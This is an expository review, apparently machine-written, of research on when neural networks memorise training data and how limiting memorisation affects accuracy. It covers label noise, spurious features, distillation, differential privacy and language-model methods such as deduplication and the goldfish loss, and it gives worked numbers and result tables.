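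The networks probably differ in the quality of their features. A network with better features can infer more labels from the rest of the data, so it has fewer left to memorise and does better on new pictures. The theory is about the labels a given network cannot infer, and whether it does better to memorise them or get them wrong. When Feldman and Zhang compared ResNet50 with three other designs, differences in the memorisation estimates were closely correlated with differences in accuracy, as this explanation suggests.

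Arpit and colleagues used regularisers to reduce networks' ability to fit random labels, with little effect on test accuracy for true labels, and concluded that memorisation is not necessary for learning. Feldman replies that these networks were still memorising. Nearly all of them fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was at most 78%, so their average memorisation score was at least about 0.2.

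### Other proofs that memorisation can be necessary

The long-tail theorem concerns memorising labels. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that a learner may also have to memorise the samples themselves, including details irrelevant to the label.

Brown and colleagues study a problem in which each sample is a string of d bits and belongs to one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes some of the bits, and the rest are random. A learner with many strings from a cluster can identify the fixed bits because they never change. With only one string, it cannot tell the fixed bits from the random ones, so it has to store a large part of the string and compare new strings with it. They prove that for such problems, any learner with close to the best possible accuracy must store an amount of information proportional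 to n × d, where n is the number of training samples. This is a constant fraction of the whole training set. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), a follow-up, also suggests that such memorisation is necessary when high-dimensional binary data contain only one relevant sample.

The proof assumes that the clusters are independent, which is a strong simplification for photographs or text. But if a similar result holds for images, it would help explain why Becker and colleagues' penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. The penalty removes details that identify individual pictures, and with few pictures of a kind, the network cannot learn which of those details it will need to classify new pictures.

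Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, reach a similar conclusion without any rare samples. They study linear regression with more input dimensions than training samples, where the labels are numbers with random noise of variance σ². Memorisation here means a training error below the noise level, which is possible only if the model fits some of the noise. They prove that the best predictions on new data require a training error of at most about

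σ⁴ / (σ² + 1 − 1/γ)

where γ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. With γ = 2 and σ² = 0.01, this is about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the noise variance. Once training error is well above this threshold, the extra error on new data grows at least in proportion to it.

In the same setting, Cheng and colleagues show that a small amount of regularisation gives slightly better predictions than fitting the training data exactly. The best model fits most of the noise but not all of it.

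### Learning rules and exceptions together

In the long-tail theory, memorising a sample is useful because the test set contains similar samples. But some exceptions have no similar samples there. Knowing that the past tense of "go" is "went", for example, does not help with any other verb. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies whether a model can memorise such exceptions without getting worse at the general rule.

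In their model, each input is a random vector. Most labels follow a rule that gives +1 on one side of a fixed plane and −1 on the other. The remaining labels, a share ε, are random and represent facts. The learner does not know which labels are facts, so it cannot distinguish them from label noise. The model differs from one with label noise in its evaluation, which counts both errors in applying the rule to new inputs and errors in recalling the facts.

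Farné and colleagues calculate the error on the rule and the error in recalling the facts for very large datasets, as they vary the strength of the regulariser. In one case, 10% of the labels are facts and there are about 2.2 samples per input dimension. The best possible learner, which knows how the data arise but not the rule, misapplies the rule to 20.1% of new inputs. A linear classifier can reach 20.8% or 20.9%, depending on the loss, but no strength of regularisation lets it also recall the facts well. Recall gets steadily worse as regularisation gets stronger, while error on the rule is lowest at an intermediate strength.

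Kernel methods, which compare each new input with all the training inputs, can do much better at both learning the rule and storing the exceptions. Their behaviour in this model depends on two numbers, one for the linear part of the comparison, which learns the rule, and one for the nonlinear part, which stores the exceptions. A kernel derived from ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, recalled the exceptions nearly perfectly and still applied the rule well. Another kernel could not do both. How much memorising exceptions harms performance on new inputs therefore depends on whether the model has spare capacity to store them without disturbing the rule.

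Recalling the facts never raises accuracy on new inputs in this model, because each fact is isolated. For several of the methods, the regulariser strength that gave the lowest error on the rule also made recall worse. Memorisation can therefore raise test error here, an effect that the long-tail theory leaves out.

In a CIFAR-10 version of the task, kernel methods with fixed features again had to trade accuracy on the rule against recall of the facts. Deeper neural networks, which learn their own features, kept their recall of the facts while generalising better.

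## Which other limits on memorisation raise test accuracy, and which lower it?

Stopping a network from fitting wrong labels raises test accuracy, by 20 points in some experiments. Other limits on memorisation give mixed results. Discouraging a network from memorising exceptions to a misleading rule raises accuracy on the groups for which the rule fails, but usually lowers average accuracy somewhat. Distillation raises accuracy for most pairs of teacher and student but lowers it for some. General regularisers such as dropout can make noise harder to fit without changing accuracy much. Differential privacy limits the influence of every sample, and should lower accuracy mainly on rare ones. Nearly all of these methods change something besides memorisation, so a gain or loss in accuracy may not come from reduced memorisation.

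### Why networks fit wrong labels late

Networks learn what many samples have in common before they learn individual samples. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a simple network for one pass over the data, 100 times from different random states. With real data, the network got some samples right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. When they replaced the images with noise, the number of runs in which the network got a sample right varied between samples only about as much as chance would produce. Real data therefore contain easy samples, which fit patterns that the network learns within one pass.

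Wrong labels do not fit such patterns, so networks learn them later. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Razavian and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 after changing 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled pictures, but it later switched to the wrong labels.

They prove that the same thing happens in a linear model with two classes, so it is not peculiar to deep networks. With the class loss, −log p(y), each sample's gradient is weighted by the size of the difference between the predicted probability and the label. Suppose 8,000 samples have correct labels and 2,000 have wrong ones. At the start, the model gives both classes a probability of 0.5, so every sample has a weight of 0.5. The correct labels have a total weight of 4,000 and the wrong ones 1,000,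 so the model learns the true classes. Once it gives the true class a probability of 0.95, the total weight of the correct labels falls to 8,000 × 0.05 = 400, while that of the wrong ones rises to 2,000 × 0.95 = 1,900. If the inputs have enough dimensions, the model can then fit the wrong labels using directions unrelated to the classes.

Measurements on a real network are consistent with this account. Maini trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong and found that the mislabelled pictures contributed about as much to the parameter changes as the other 90%. For most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels, the two groups also pushed the parameters in nearly opposite directions, so fitting the wrong labels worked against what the network learned from the correct ones.

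### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues use the network's early predictions to stop it from fitting wrong labels later. For each training picture, they keep a running average t of the probabilities that the network has given to each class so far. They then add a term to the loss:

loss = −log p(y) + λ log(1 − Σ p(c) t(c))

The sum runs over all classes c. The added term falls as the network's current prediction p agrees more closely with t, so minimising it encourages predictions that match the network's earlier ones.

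In a two-class example with invented numbers, the network and the running average both give the true class a probability of 0.9, and λ is 2. In the table, a negative pull raises the probability of the true class, and a positive pull lowers it.

| The picture's label | Pull from the class loss | Pull from the added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Wrong | +0.9 | −0.8 | +0.1 |

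The added term prevents memorisation by almost cancelling the wrong label's influence on training. It also has a separate effect: correctly labelled pictures keep a strong influence long after the class loss alone would have stopped teaching the network anything from them.

Liu and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a 34-layer ResNet and different shares of random labels. The test labels were correct.

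| Share of random labels | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, early-learning regularisation | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.0% | 91.2% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 81.9% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| 60% | 74.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 59.3% |
| 80% | 53.8% | 73.9% | 18.1% | 29.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain in test accuracy grows steadily with the share of random labels, from 4 points to 20, as expected if the method works by keeping the network from memorising them. On CIFAR-100, the gain drops when 80% of the labels are random. There are then only about 100 correct labels per class, so the network's early predictions are probably too poor to guide training.

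Not all of the improvement in such tables comes from less memorisation. On CIFAR-10 with 80% random labels, a different learning-rate schedule raised accuracy from 73.9% to 80.7%. Liu and colleagues also built an extended version with three additions: two networks that supply each other's running averages, an average over the network's past parameters, and mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures. In a separate comparison at 80% random labels, these additions together raised accuracy from 72.5% to 88.6%. Results also depend on how researchers report them. At 90% random labels, the extended version scored 75.2% when Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point on separate data, and 78.7% when they reported the best accuracy at any point in training, as some earlier work had done.

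The long-tail theory implies a weakness in the method. A rare picture with a correct label can look just like a mislabelled one, because the early network gets both wrong. For the Iron Throne, the running average would probably favour some other class, and the added term would then make it harder for the network to learn "chair". When many labels are wrong, ignoring them raises accuracy by more than this effect lowers it, but when the labels are clean, only the harmful effect is left.

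#### Real label noise

Clothing1M contains a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, with labels taken from the surrounding text. About 38.5% of the labels are wrong. Ordinary training of a ResNet-50 reached 69.1% test accuracy, early-learning regularisation 72.9% and its extended version 74.8%. The gains are smaller than with random labels on CIFAR. Labels from shopping websites contain systematic mistakes, such as confusion between similar garments, which a network can learn as shared patterns early in training.

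Newer methods use a small set of images whose labels people have checked. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) uses 2,000 such images to decide how much weight each noisy sample gets. The method reaches 85.6% on the noisiest set of labels in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with realistic label errors, and 74.16% on Clothing1M, slightly less than Liu and colleagues' extended version, which uses no checked labels. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) uses checked data to correct the noisy labels, then trains on them, and reaches 80.23% on Clothing1M.

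The last result is more than 5 points above the extended version of early-learning regularisation, but it provides little evidence about memorisation. After a label is corrected, the network can still memorise the picture, now with the correct label. The checked labels also supply information that the noisy data do not contain.

### Confining memorisation to chosen neurons

Example-tied dropout lets the network memorise, then removes what it memorised. Maini splits each layer into generalisation neurons, which are active for every picture, and memorisation neurons. Each picture has its own small set of memorisation neurons, which are active in training only for that picture. Details that help with only one picture tend to end up in that picture's own neurons, because changing those neurons does not affect the network's output for other pictures. At test time, Maini switches all memorisation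 neurons off.

The test used the nine-layer ResNet with 10% wrong labels on three datasets, one of them SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy on wrong labels, memorisation neurons on | 99.3% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Same, neurons off | 3.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Training accuracy on correct labels, neurons on | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
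| Same, neurons off | 90.8% | 99.2% | 95.8% |
| Test accuracy, neurons on | 79.3% | 99.0% | 89.5% |
| Same, neurons off | 82.7% | 99.3% | 89.6% |

Switching the neurons off removed almost all memorisation of wrong labels. Test accuracy rose by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.3 and 0.1 points on the other two datasets. Since the parameters are the same before and after, neither the learning rate nor extra training can explain the change. This makes the effect easier to isolate than that of a penalty during training.

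On CIFAR-10, the network also forgot about 9% of the pictures that had kept their original labels, or roughly 4,000. Maini looked at these and found that most were ambiguous, mislabelled in the original dataset, or unusual pictures that the network had to memorise to get right. According to the long-tail theory, forgetting the unusual ones should lower test accuracy. The benefit of forgetting the added wrong labels, which made up 10% of all labels, outweighed this loss on CIFAR-10 and nearly cancelled it out on SVHN. An experiment without added wrong labels would measure the loss separately.

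With the memorisation neurons off, accuracy on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 training pictures was still 8 points above test accuracy, down from about 21 points, so the generalisation neurons had memorised some labels too. Across the 12 combinations of sizes that Maini tried for the two groups of neurons, the network kept 84% to 95% of the correct labels and 3% to 7% of the wrong ones. Settings that kept more correct labels generally kept more wrong ones.

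The table compares a network with itself, not with a normally trained network. A network trained with ordinary dropout at a similar level still memorised 99.5% of the wrong labels. This result is for training accuracy, so it does not show how much test accuracy example-tied dropout gains over a well-tuned standard network.

### How memorising exceptions protects a wrong rule

Memorisation can also do harm when the labels are correct. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of cows and camels. In 900, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand, and in the other 100 the backgrounds are swapped. The background is a spurious feature, and it is often easier to learn than the animal's shape.

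A network that relies on the background gets 900 pictures right. If it can't memorise, it can fit the remaining 100 only by learning what cows and camels look like. If it can memorise, it may learn those 100 by rote. Its training accuracy is then 100% and its loss is close to 0, so nothing pushes it to use the animal's appearance. On new pictures in which background and animal are unrelated, it is right half of the time.

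In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) built an artificial version of this problem. Each input has a core feature that determines the label, a spurious feature that agrees with the label in 90% of training samples, and random numbers specific to that sample. The spurious feature is five times as large as the core feature, so the model learns it faster. When the random numbers were almost 0, the model first learned the spurious feature, but with further training it got nearly all new samples right. When the random numbers were larger, the model used them to memorise the training samples whose spurious feature disagreed with the label, and it got new samples of that kind wrong. They also prove, for linear models and very large training sets, that a model trained with the larger random numbers almost always follows the spurious feature on new inputs.

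This is direct evidence that the ability to memorise can cause poor generalisation, because the two runs differ only in whether the inputs include random numbers that the network can use to memorise. But the problem is small and artificial, and removing the random numbers also makes the inputs less noisy.

The average memorisation score would understate the fall in accuracy. In the example with cows and camels, a network would misclassify any of the 100 exceptions it had not trained on, so each has a score of about 1 and the average is 0.1. But accuracy falls from 100% on the training pictures to 50% on the new ones. The average score equals the generalisation gap only if new data come from the same source as the training data, and the new pictures do not.

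### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues propose a training method that removes the advantage of the spurious feature. They first train two auxiliary networks, each on a random half of the training set, and use each to predict the labels of the other half. Neither network has memorised the labels it predicts, because it was not trained on them. For a cow on sand, the networks will mostly predict "camel", which shows that the label goes against the easy rule.

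The main network then trains on a loss computed from combined probabilities. For each class, the method multiplies the main network's probability by the held-out probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the held-out prediction for a cow on sand is 0.1 for "cow" and 0.9 for "camel". If the main network is undecided between the two, the combined probability of "cow" is 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. To raise the combined probability to 0.9, the main network has to give "cow" a probability of 0.988. For a cow on grass, the held-out prediction is already 0.9 for "cow", so an undecided main network has a loss of only 0.11. The main network can therefore reduce its loss most by learning features that work when the background is misleading. The held-out predictions are no longer needed after training.

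The method was tested on four datasets that contain spurious features. Waterbirds has images of water and land birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. The task in CelebA is to predict whether a celebrity has blond hair, which is correlated with gender. In MultiNLI it is to classify how two sentences relate, and negation words are a misleading clue. In CivilComments it is to predict whether a comment is toxic. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, such as water birds on land.

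| Dataset | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, memorisation-aware | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, memorisation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 90.4% | 72.6% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 92.4% | 47.2% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 79.4% | 67.9% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% | 84.3% | 69.5% | 74.0% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose on all four datasets, by 43 points on CelebA. Average accuracy fell on three of them, by 3 to 7 points. Giving up a shortcut that works for most samples lowers accuracy on those samples, so the method improves generalisation only if it is judged by accuracy on the groups where the shortcut fails.

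These figures come from using a validation set with group labels to choose the settings and the stopping point. Without those labels, the gain on the worst group of CivilComments shrinks to 0.9 points. The choice of settings also matters a great deal for ordinary training, which averaged 97.3% on Waterbirds with group labels in the validation set and 83.5% without them.

#### Was less memorisation the cause?

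Bayat and colleagues estimated memorisation scores on Waterbirds with a method that does not require retraining. After ordinary training, birds on mismatched backgrounds had higher scores than the others. After memorisation-aware training, scores were lower overall and about equal across groups. They conclude that memorisation-aware training improved generalisation by reducing memorisation.

Memorisation may have fallen because generalisation improved, rather than the reverse. The modified loss does not prevent the main network from memorising a water bird on land. The method makes the background less useful, and a network that has learned to recognise the bird can fit that label without memorising it. The evidence from GroupDRO, an older method that minimises the loss of the worst group and uses group labels in training, is consistent with this. GroupDRO also lowered the memorisation scores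 somewhat, and its worst-group accuracies (86.5%, 88.3%, 73.4% and 73.8%) are close to those in the table.

#### Good, bad and ugly memorisation

Bayat and colleagues also distinguish three effects of memorisation. They trained regression models to predict noisy values of a smooth curve until the training loss was below 0.000001. The inputs again contained random numbers specific to each sample, at three sizes.

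- Good: the random numbers are small (0.0001). The model learns the curve, then uses them to store the noise in each training value. Its predictions for new inputs stay close to the curve.
- Bad: the random numbers are larger (0.001). The model relies on them too early and learns the curve only in part.
- Ugly: there are no random numbers. The model can fit the noise only by bending the curve itself through every point, so its predictions between the points are wild.

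All three models fit their training data almost perfectly, so the amount of fitting does not explain why memorisation is harmless in one and harmful in the other two. That depends on whether the model can store exceptions without disturbing the rule, as in Farné and colleagues' model of rules and facts.

Removing the random numbers raised test accuracy in the problem with the spurious feature but sharply lowered it here. The exceptions in the first problem had correct labels, so one rule fitted all the data, and a model that could not memorise had to find it. No simple rule fits random noise, so a model that has to fit the noise but can't store it separately damages the rule it has learned.

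### Two opposite predictions about spurious features

Bayat and colleagues say that a network that can memorise keeps its spurious features. This seems to contradict Becker and colleagues, who say their penalty hurt on CIFAR-100 because a network that can't memorise turns to spurious features.

Both groups can be right, depending on whether the training set contains exceptions to the usual backgrounds. If it includes cows on sand, a network that can't memorise those pictures has to learn something better than the background. If all ten pictures of otters show a riverbank, the network can classify every one by the mud, and blocking memorisation does not push it to learn anything else. Small datasets have fewer exceptions, which would explain why Becker and colleagues' penalty needed a lot of data to help. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

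A network that memorises less can still generalise worse. *Anatomy of a failure* compares networks trained to detect tumours in two kinds of image of the same prostate tissue, one taken with infrared light and the other with ordinary light after staining. Networks trained on the infrared images reached 76.4% test accuracy, compared with 83.9% for the stained ones, and had a larger generalisation gap (11.2 points against 6.2), but they memorised fewer of the hardest 5% of training images. They had learned simple colour-like signals that fitted most of the training data, and they fitted the rest using slight variations of those signals that did not carry over to new patients.

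The images came from 14 patients, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test set. When the researchers leave an image out of training, other images of the same patient remain, so a network can still get it right by using a feature peculiar to that patient. The image then has a low memorisation score, although the feature is useless for other patients. Limiting the memorisation of single samples therefore does not stop the network from learning such features.

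In the infrared networks, removing the hardest 5% of training images raised test accuracy by 2.36 points, and example-tied dropout in the last layer raised it by 2.4. About a dozen other methods, including mixup and several designed to counter spurious features, added between 0.1 and 4.0 points. The margin of error on each accuracy was 5 points or more. The gains are too uncertain, and too similar across methods, to attribute any of them to reduced memorisation.

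### General regularisers

Regularisers such as dropout do not target particular samples. Arpit and colleagues used them to make noise harder to fit, with little loss of test accuracy, but the networks still memorised many real labels. The result therefore does not show what would happen to test accuracy if the networks could not memorise those labels.

Another of their experiments suggests that limiting capacity can lower test accuracy when the data contain noise. They replaced some MNIST images with noise and trained networks of different sizes. On clean data, a network with 4,096 neurons per layer was close to the best possible, but with noise images in the training set, larger networks did better. Arpit and colleagues suggest that a larger network has room to store the noise without disturbing what it learns from real images, as in the good case of Bayat and colleagues. They saw the same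 trend with noise images on CIFAR-10 but not with random labels, where network size made no difference to test accuracy. A noise image is easy to keep apart because it looks like nothing else in the dataset, but a picture of a dog labelled "chair" resembles other dogs, so fitting it is more likely to interfere with what the network learns from them.

### Distillation

The two earlier distillation results come from a larger experiment. Lukasik and colleagues used two teachers to train small networks, called students, of six depths on CIFAR-100. Each cell gives training accuracy, then test accuracy.

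| Layers in the student | No teacher | 56-layer teacher | 110-layer teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% / 57% | 67% / 60% | 65% / 59% |
| 14 | 82% / 65% | 81% / 69% | 68% / 58% |
| 20 | 90% / 67% | 88% / 71% | 78% / 64% |
| 32 | 98% / 69% | 94% / 74% | 95% / 73% |
| 44 | 100% / 71% | 97% / 75% | 98% / 74% |
| 56 | 100% / 71% | 98% / 75% | 99% / 75% |

The gap between training and test accuracy shrank for all 12 pairs of student and teacher, so every student memorised less by the average score. Test accuracy rose for ten pairs and fell for two, the 14-layer and 20-layer students of the 110-layer teacher. These two students also lost the most training accuracy (14 and 12 points). With the 56-layer teacher, students of the same depths lost 1 or 2 points of training accuracy and gained 4 points on the test set. Less memorisation thus came with better test accuracy only when the student still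 fitted most of its training data.

#### Which samples the student stops memorising

Lukasik and colleagues examined which training pictures the 32-layer student memorised less because of distillation from the 110-layer teacher. They had sorted the pictures by how the memorisation score changes as networks get deeper. The score rises with depth for 17.5% of all pictures, but this group made up 97.2% of the pictures that the student memorised less.

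Pictures whose memorisation score rises with network depth are often mislabelled or could carry more than one label. One example is a picture labelled "willow tree" that a 110-layer network classifies as a forest. A deeper network is better at recognising the forest, so it is less likely to predict "willow tree" when the picture is missing from its training set, and the score rises. A student that learns from the teacher's probabilities does not have to fit the doubtful label, and Lukasik and colleagues suggest that this leaves it more capacity for pictures it can learn from.

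Distillation would then work much like early-learning regularisation, except that the student learns from another network's predictions instead of its own earlier ones. This explains how memorisation can fall while accuracy rises without contradicting the long-tail theory, in which memorising doubtful labels has little value. The fall in memorisation may not have caused the gain in accuracy, though, because the student also had the extra information in the teacher's outputs.

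### Differential privacy

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any one sample can affect the result of training. Training is differentially private with parameter ε if adding or removing any one sample from the training set never makes any outcome more than e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε means a stricter guarantee. Many versions also allow a very small exception δ, which the calculations below ignore.

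The guarantee puts a ceiling on the memorisation score, because that score also compares training with and without one sample. Suppose that a picture is the only one of its kind and there are ten classes, so a network that has not trained on it gets its label right 10% of the time. Two limits apply to a network that has trained on it. Its chance of being right can be at most e^ε times as high, or 0.1 × e^ε. Its chance of being wrong can't fall below 0.9 / e^ε. The stricter of the two gives the ceiling:

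| ε | Highest possible accuracy on the picture | Highest possible memorisation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 74% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.86 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 0.90 |

#### Who bears the cost

The same table shows why small groups should lose most. The guarantee weakens as the number of similar samples grows, because kε replaces ε for a group of k samples. With ε = 1, a network can label a kind of picture correctly at most 27% of the time if it saw one example, 74% if it saw two and 96% if it saw three. This ceiling has no practical effect on common kinds of picture, which have hundreds of samples, or on pictures that the network can label correctly from the rest of the data without memorising their labels.

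In Feldman's model, capping memorisation scores at 0.5 added between 1.5 and 3.5 points to the test error. With ten classes, that cap corresponds to ε of about 1.8. Real training methods also lose accuracy for other reasons.

#### Clipping and noise

At each step, the usual method for private training computes a parameter change for each sample, shortens any change that exceeds a fixed length, adds the changes up, and then adds random noise in proportion to that fixed length. The shortening, called gradient clipping, limits how much one sample can change the network, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

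Clipping mostly affects the samples with the largest gradients. Maini found that mislabelled images and unusual but correctly labelled images both have far larger gradients than typical, correctly labelled ones. Clipping should therefore limit memorisation of both kinds, which helps test accuracy where the labels are wrong but hurts it where the images are only unusual.

The noise affects everything the network learns, but it damages rare patterns more than common ones. Suppose clipping limits each sample to a pull of 1 and the noise has a typical size of 50. If 500 pictures of a common kind pull in the same direction, their total pull of 500 is ten times the noise, while a single rare picture's pull of 1 is far smaller than the noise. Larger datasets reduce the damage to common patterns, because the shared pull grows with the number of samples, but they don't help a picture that remains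 the only one of its kind.

A loose privacy guarantee limits memorisation too little to explain much of any loss in accuracy. At ε = 8, the guarantee would allow a network to memorise a unique picture almost perfectly. If a network loses accuracy at that level, the cause is the clipping and noise used in training, which may make shared patterns harder to learn or suppress memorisation more than the guarantee requires. Training once with clipping alone and once with noise alone, and measuring memorisation scores each time, would help to tell these causes apart.

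## Does the pattern hold for language models and pre-trained encoders?

The pattern broadly holds. Language models can usually memorise less text without doing worse on new text, but they seldom do much better. They lose accuracy when a method also removes rare facts that a task needs. One study of image encoders trained without class labels found that memorisation helps later tasks. Another study found that encoders trained with captions become more accurate as memorisation falls, probably in part because some captions are wrong.

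### What memorisation means for a language model

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Each prediction is therefore a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes, and training uses the same class loss, −log p(y). Feldman's definition still applies in principle, but most researchers use a simpler test. They give the model the start of a training passage and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word.

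In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) distinguish this verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, where a model can answer questions about a fact it has seen only in documents. Factual memorisation involves some generalisation, because the question is worded differently from the document. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on documents about invented events, mixed with ordinary web text. The models' answers improved least when the training documents were bare lists of facts, and more when they were varied articles and posts. When invented documents made up half or more of the training text, the models learned them verbatim with no visible period of generalisation. A model can therefore repeat a text without gaining much usable knowledge from it.

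Researchers also measure generalisation differently for language models. They report the average loss on held-out text, or perplexity, which is e raised to the power of that loss and is better when lower. They also report scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions. Benchmark questions don't come from the same source as the training text, so the average memorisation score has no exact relationship to benchmark scores.

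The large gains from ignoring wrong labels have no close counterpart in ordinary text. An image has one correct class, but many words can reasonably come next in a sentence, so a token the model fails to predict is seldom an error in the data.

### Turning memorisation up

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, added pressure to memorise and looked for harm elsewhere. Their loss is

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

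The sharpened loss divides the model's raw scores by 0.1 before turning them into probabilities, which raises the probability of the highest-scoring token. If only two tokens are possible and the correct one has a probability of 0.4, the sharpened loss pushes its score up about 16 times as hard as the ordinary loss does. At a probability of 0.6, it pushes less than half as hard. By this arithmetic, the sharpened loss mainly corrects wrong predictions, although Zhang and Emami say it mainly reinforces confident ones.

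For each of five benchmarks, they took 1,000 questions and repeated 50 of them, with answers, in the training data. They then trained six language models at several values of α. Accuracy on the 50 repeated questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by roughly 3 to 38 percentage points over the full range of α. Accuracy on the other 950 barely changed, going from 43.6% to 43.1% for the smallest model on a set of science questions.

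Storing a few answers therefore did not measurably harm accuracy on other questions. It did not improve accuracy either, presumably because the answer to one question reveals little about the next. The experiment did not test what happens when memorisation falls, because α = 0 is ordinary training, which already memorises. Stronger pressure to memorise also made the models' writing more repetitive, which multiple-choice questions do not measure. The average overlap between different continuations of the same prompt rose from 0.37 to 0.53.

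One of Zhang and Emami's measures is hard to reconcile with the rest. As α rose, the perplexity of unseen text minus that of seen text fell from 5.70 to 0.58. They interpret this as stronger memorisation, but memorising the seen text should lower its perplexity and widen the difference.

### Learning a rule or storing a record

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, studied fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on general text is trained further on a smaller collection. They split the collection into two halves and trained a model on each. For every token in the first half, they subtracted the second model's log-probability from the first model's. Whatever a model can learn from either half cancels out, leaving what is specific to the individual record. This measure requires two models instead of thousands, and its average over all the training tokens equals, in expectation,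 the generalisation gap in loss, just as the average memorisation score equals the gap in accuracy.

In one test, the model had to give a number for each of many invented job applicants. A hidden rule computed the number from six details in the applicant's file. When the rule was easy, the model learned it within a few passes over the data and had memorised almost nothing when validation loss was lowest. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model memorised the numbers. The files were otherwise identical, so the difference in memorisation came from whether the model could learn the rule.

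In another test, 20 of the 2,000 training examples (1%) required the model to give an applicant's favourite number, which was random and appeared nowhere in the file. The model memorised these numbers far more strongly than when it trained on them alone. Its loss on the other 99% kept improving for several more passes, and each pass gave it another chance to memorise them. Stopping at the lowest validation loss therefore gives rare records the least protection.

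#### Penalising only what is specific to a record

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues then penalised the first model wherever its log-probability for a token exceeded the second model's. A penalty weight of w multiplies the training signal from such a token by 1 − w, so at w = 1 the model learns nothing more from it. The first model trains as usual on tokens that the second model predicts at least as well. Bayat and colleagues' memorisation-aware training also uses predictions from networks that did not train on the sample.

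On student essays containing personal details and on medical cases with patient identifiers, the penalty removed most of the memorisation and raised held-out loss only slightly. In the test with favourite numbers, held-out loss rose by a few thousandths of a nat, the unit of this loss. When the researchers also restricted training to a small set of added parameters, held-out loss was slightly lower than without any defence. Dropout, weight decay and about a dozen other methods hardly reduced memorisation. Differential privacy reduced it to the level of an untrained model only when most of the benefit of fine-tuning was lost.

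The penalty did little harm to the model's performance partly because the secrets were useless for predicting anything else. One applicant's phone number does not help to predict another's, so these records are outliers in the terms of the long-tail theory. The penalty would also suppress memorisation of a useful singleton, since the second model cannot predict its label either.

### Removing repeated text

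Web text contains many duplicates, which models memorise easily. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web pages. When a model trained on such data generated text without a prompt, over 1% of its tokens belonged to passages copied from the training set. Removing near-identical documents or repeated strings of 50 tokens cut this rate about tenfold. Perplexity on held-out text was no worse, and in some cases up to 10% lower. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that models trained on the deduplicated data memorise less.

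*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports the opposite effect on loss. Models with 146 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, had a higher loss on ordinary C4 validation text after extra deduplication. This may be partly because the validation text also contains copies. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of C4's validation documents had a near-duplicate in the training set, which favours a model that memorises, as the duplicates in CIFAR-100 did.

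Deduplication is also a poor test of whether memorisation causes bad generalisation, because removing copies leaves more training steps for new text. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an open language model, recommends deduplication even if it does not improve loss and benchmark scores, because it reduces leaks of training data.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the goldfish loss, which leaves a fixed share of tokens out of the loss calculation. The model still reads these tokens as context but never learns to predict them in that passage. Whether a token is left out depends only on the few tokens before it, so the same tokens are left out of every copy of a passage. If they were chosen at random each time, a model trained on the passage often enough would eventually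 learn all of it.

Small drops in per-token accuracy greatly reduce the chance that a model reproduces a long passage. A model that predicts each memorised token correctly 99.9% of the time would reproduce 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time. If it skipped every third token in training and predicted those correctly 95% of the time, the figure would drop to 1%.

Hans and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 articles with the ordinary loss and none with a goldfish loss, which skipped a quarter of the tokens. In more normal training, goldfish models scored about the same as ordinary ones on benchmarks. On one set of yes-or-no questions, adding Wikipedia to the training data helped goldfish models as much as ordinary ones, so they still learned from articles they could not recite.

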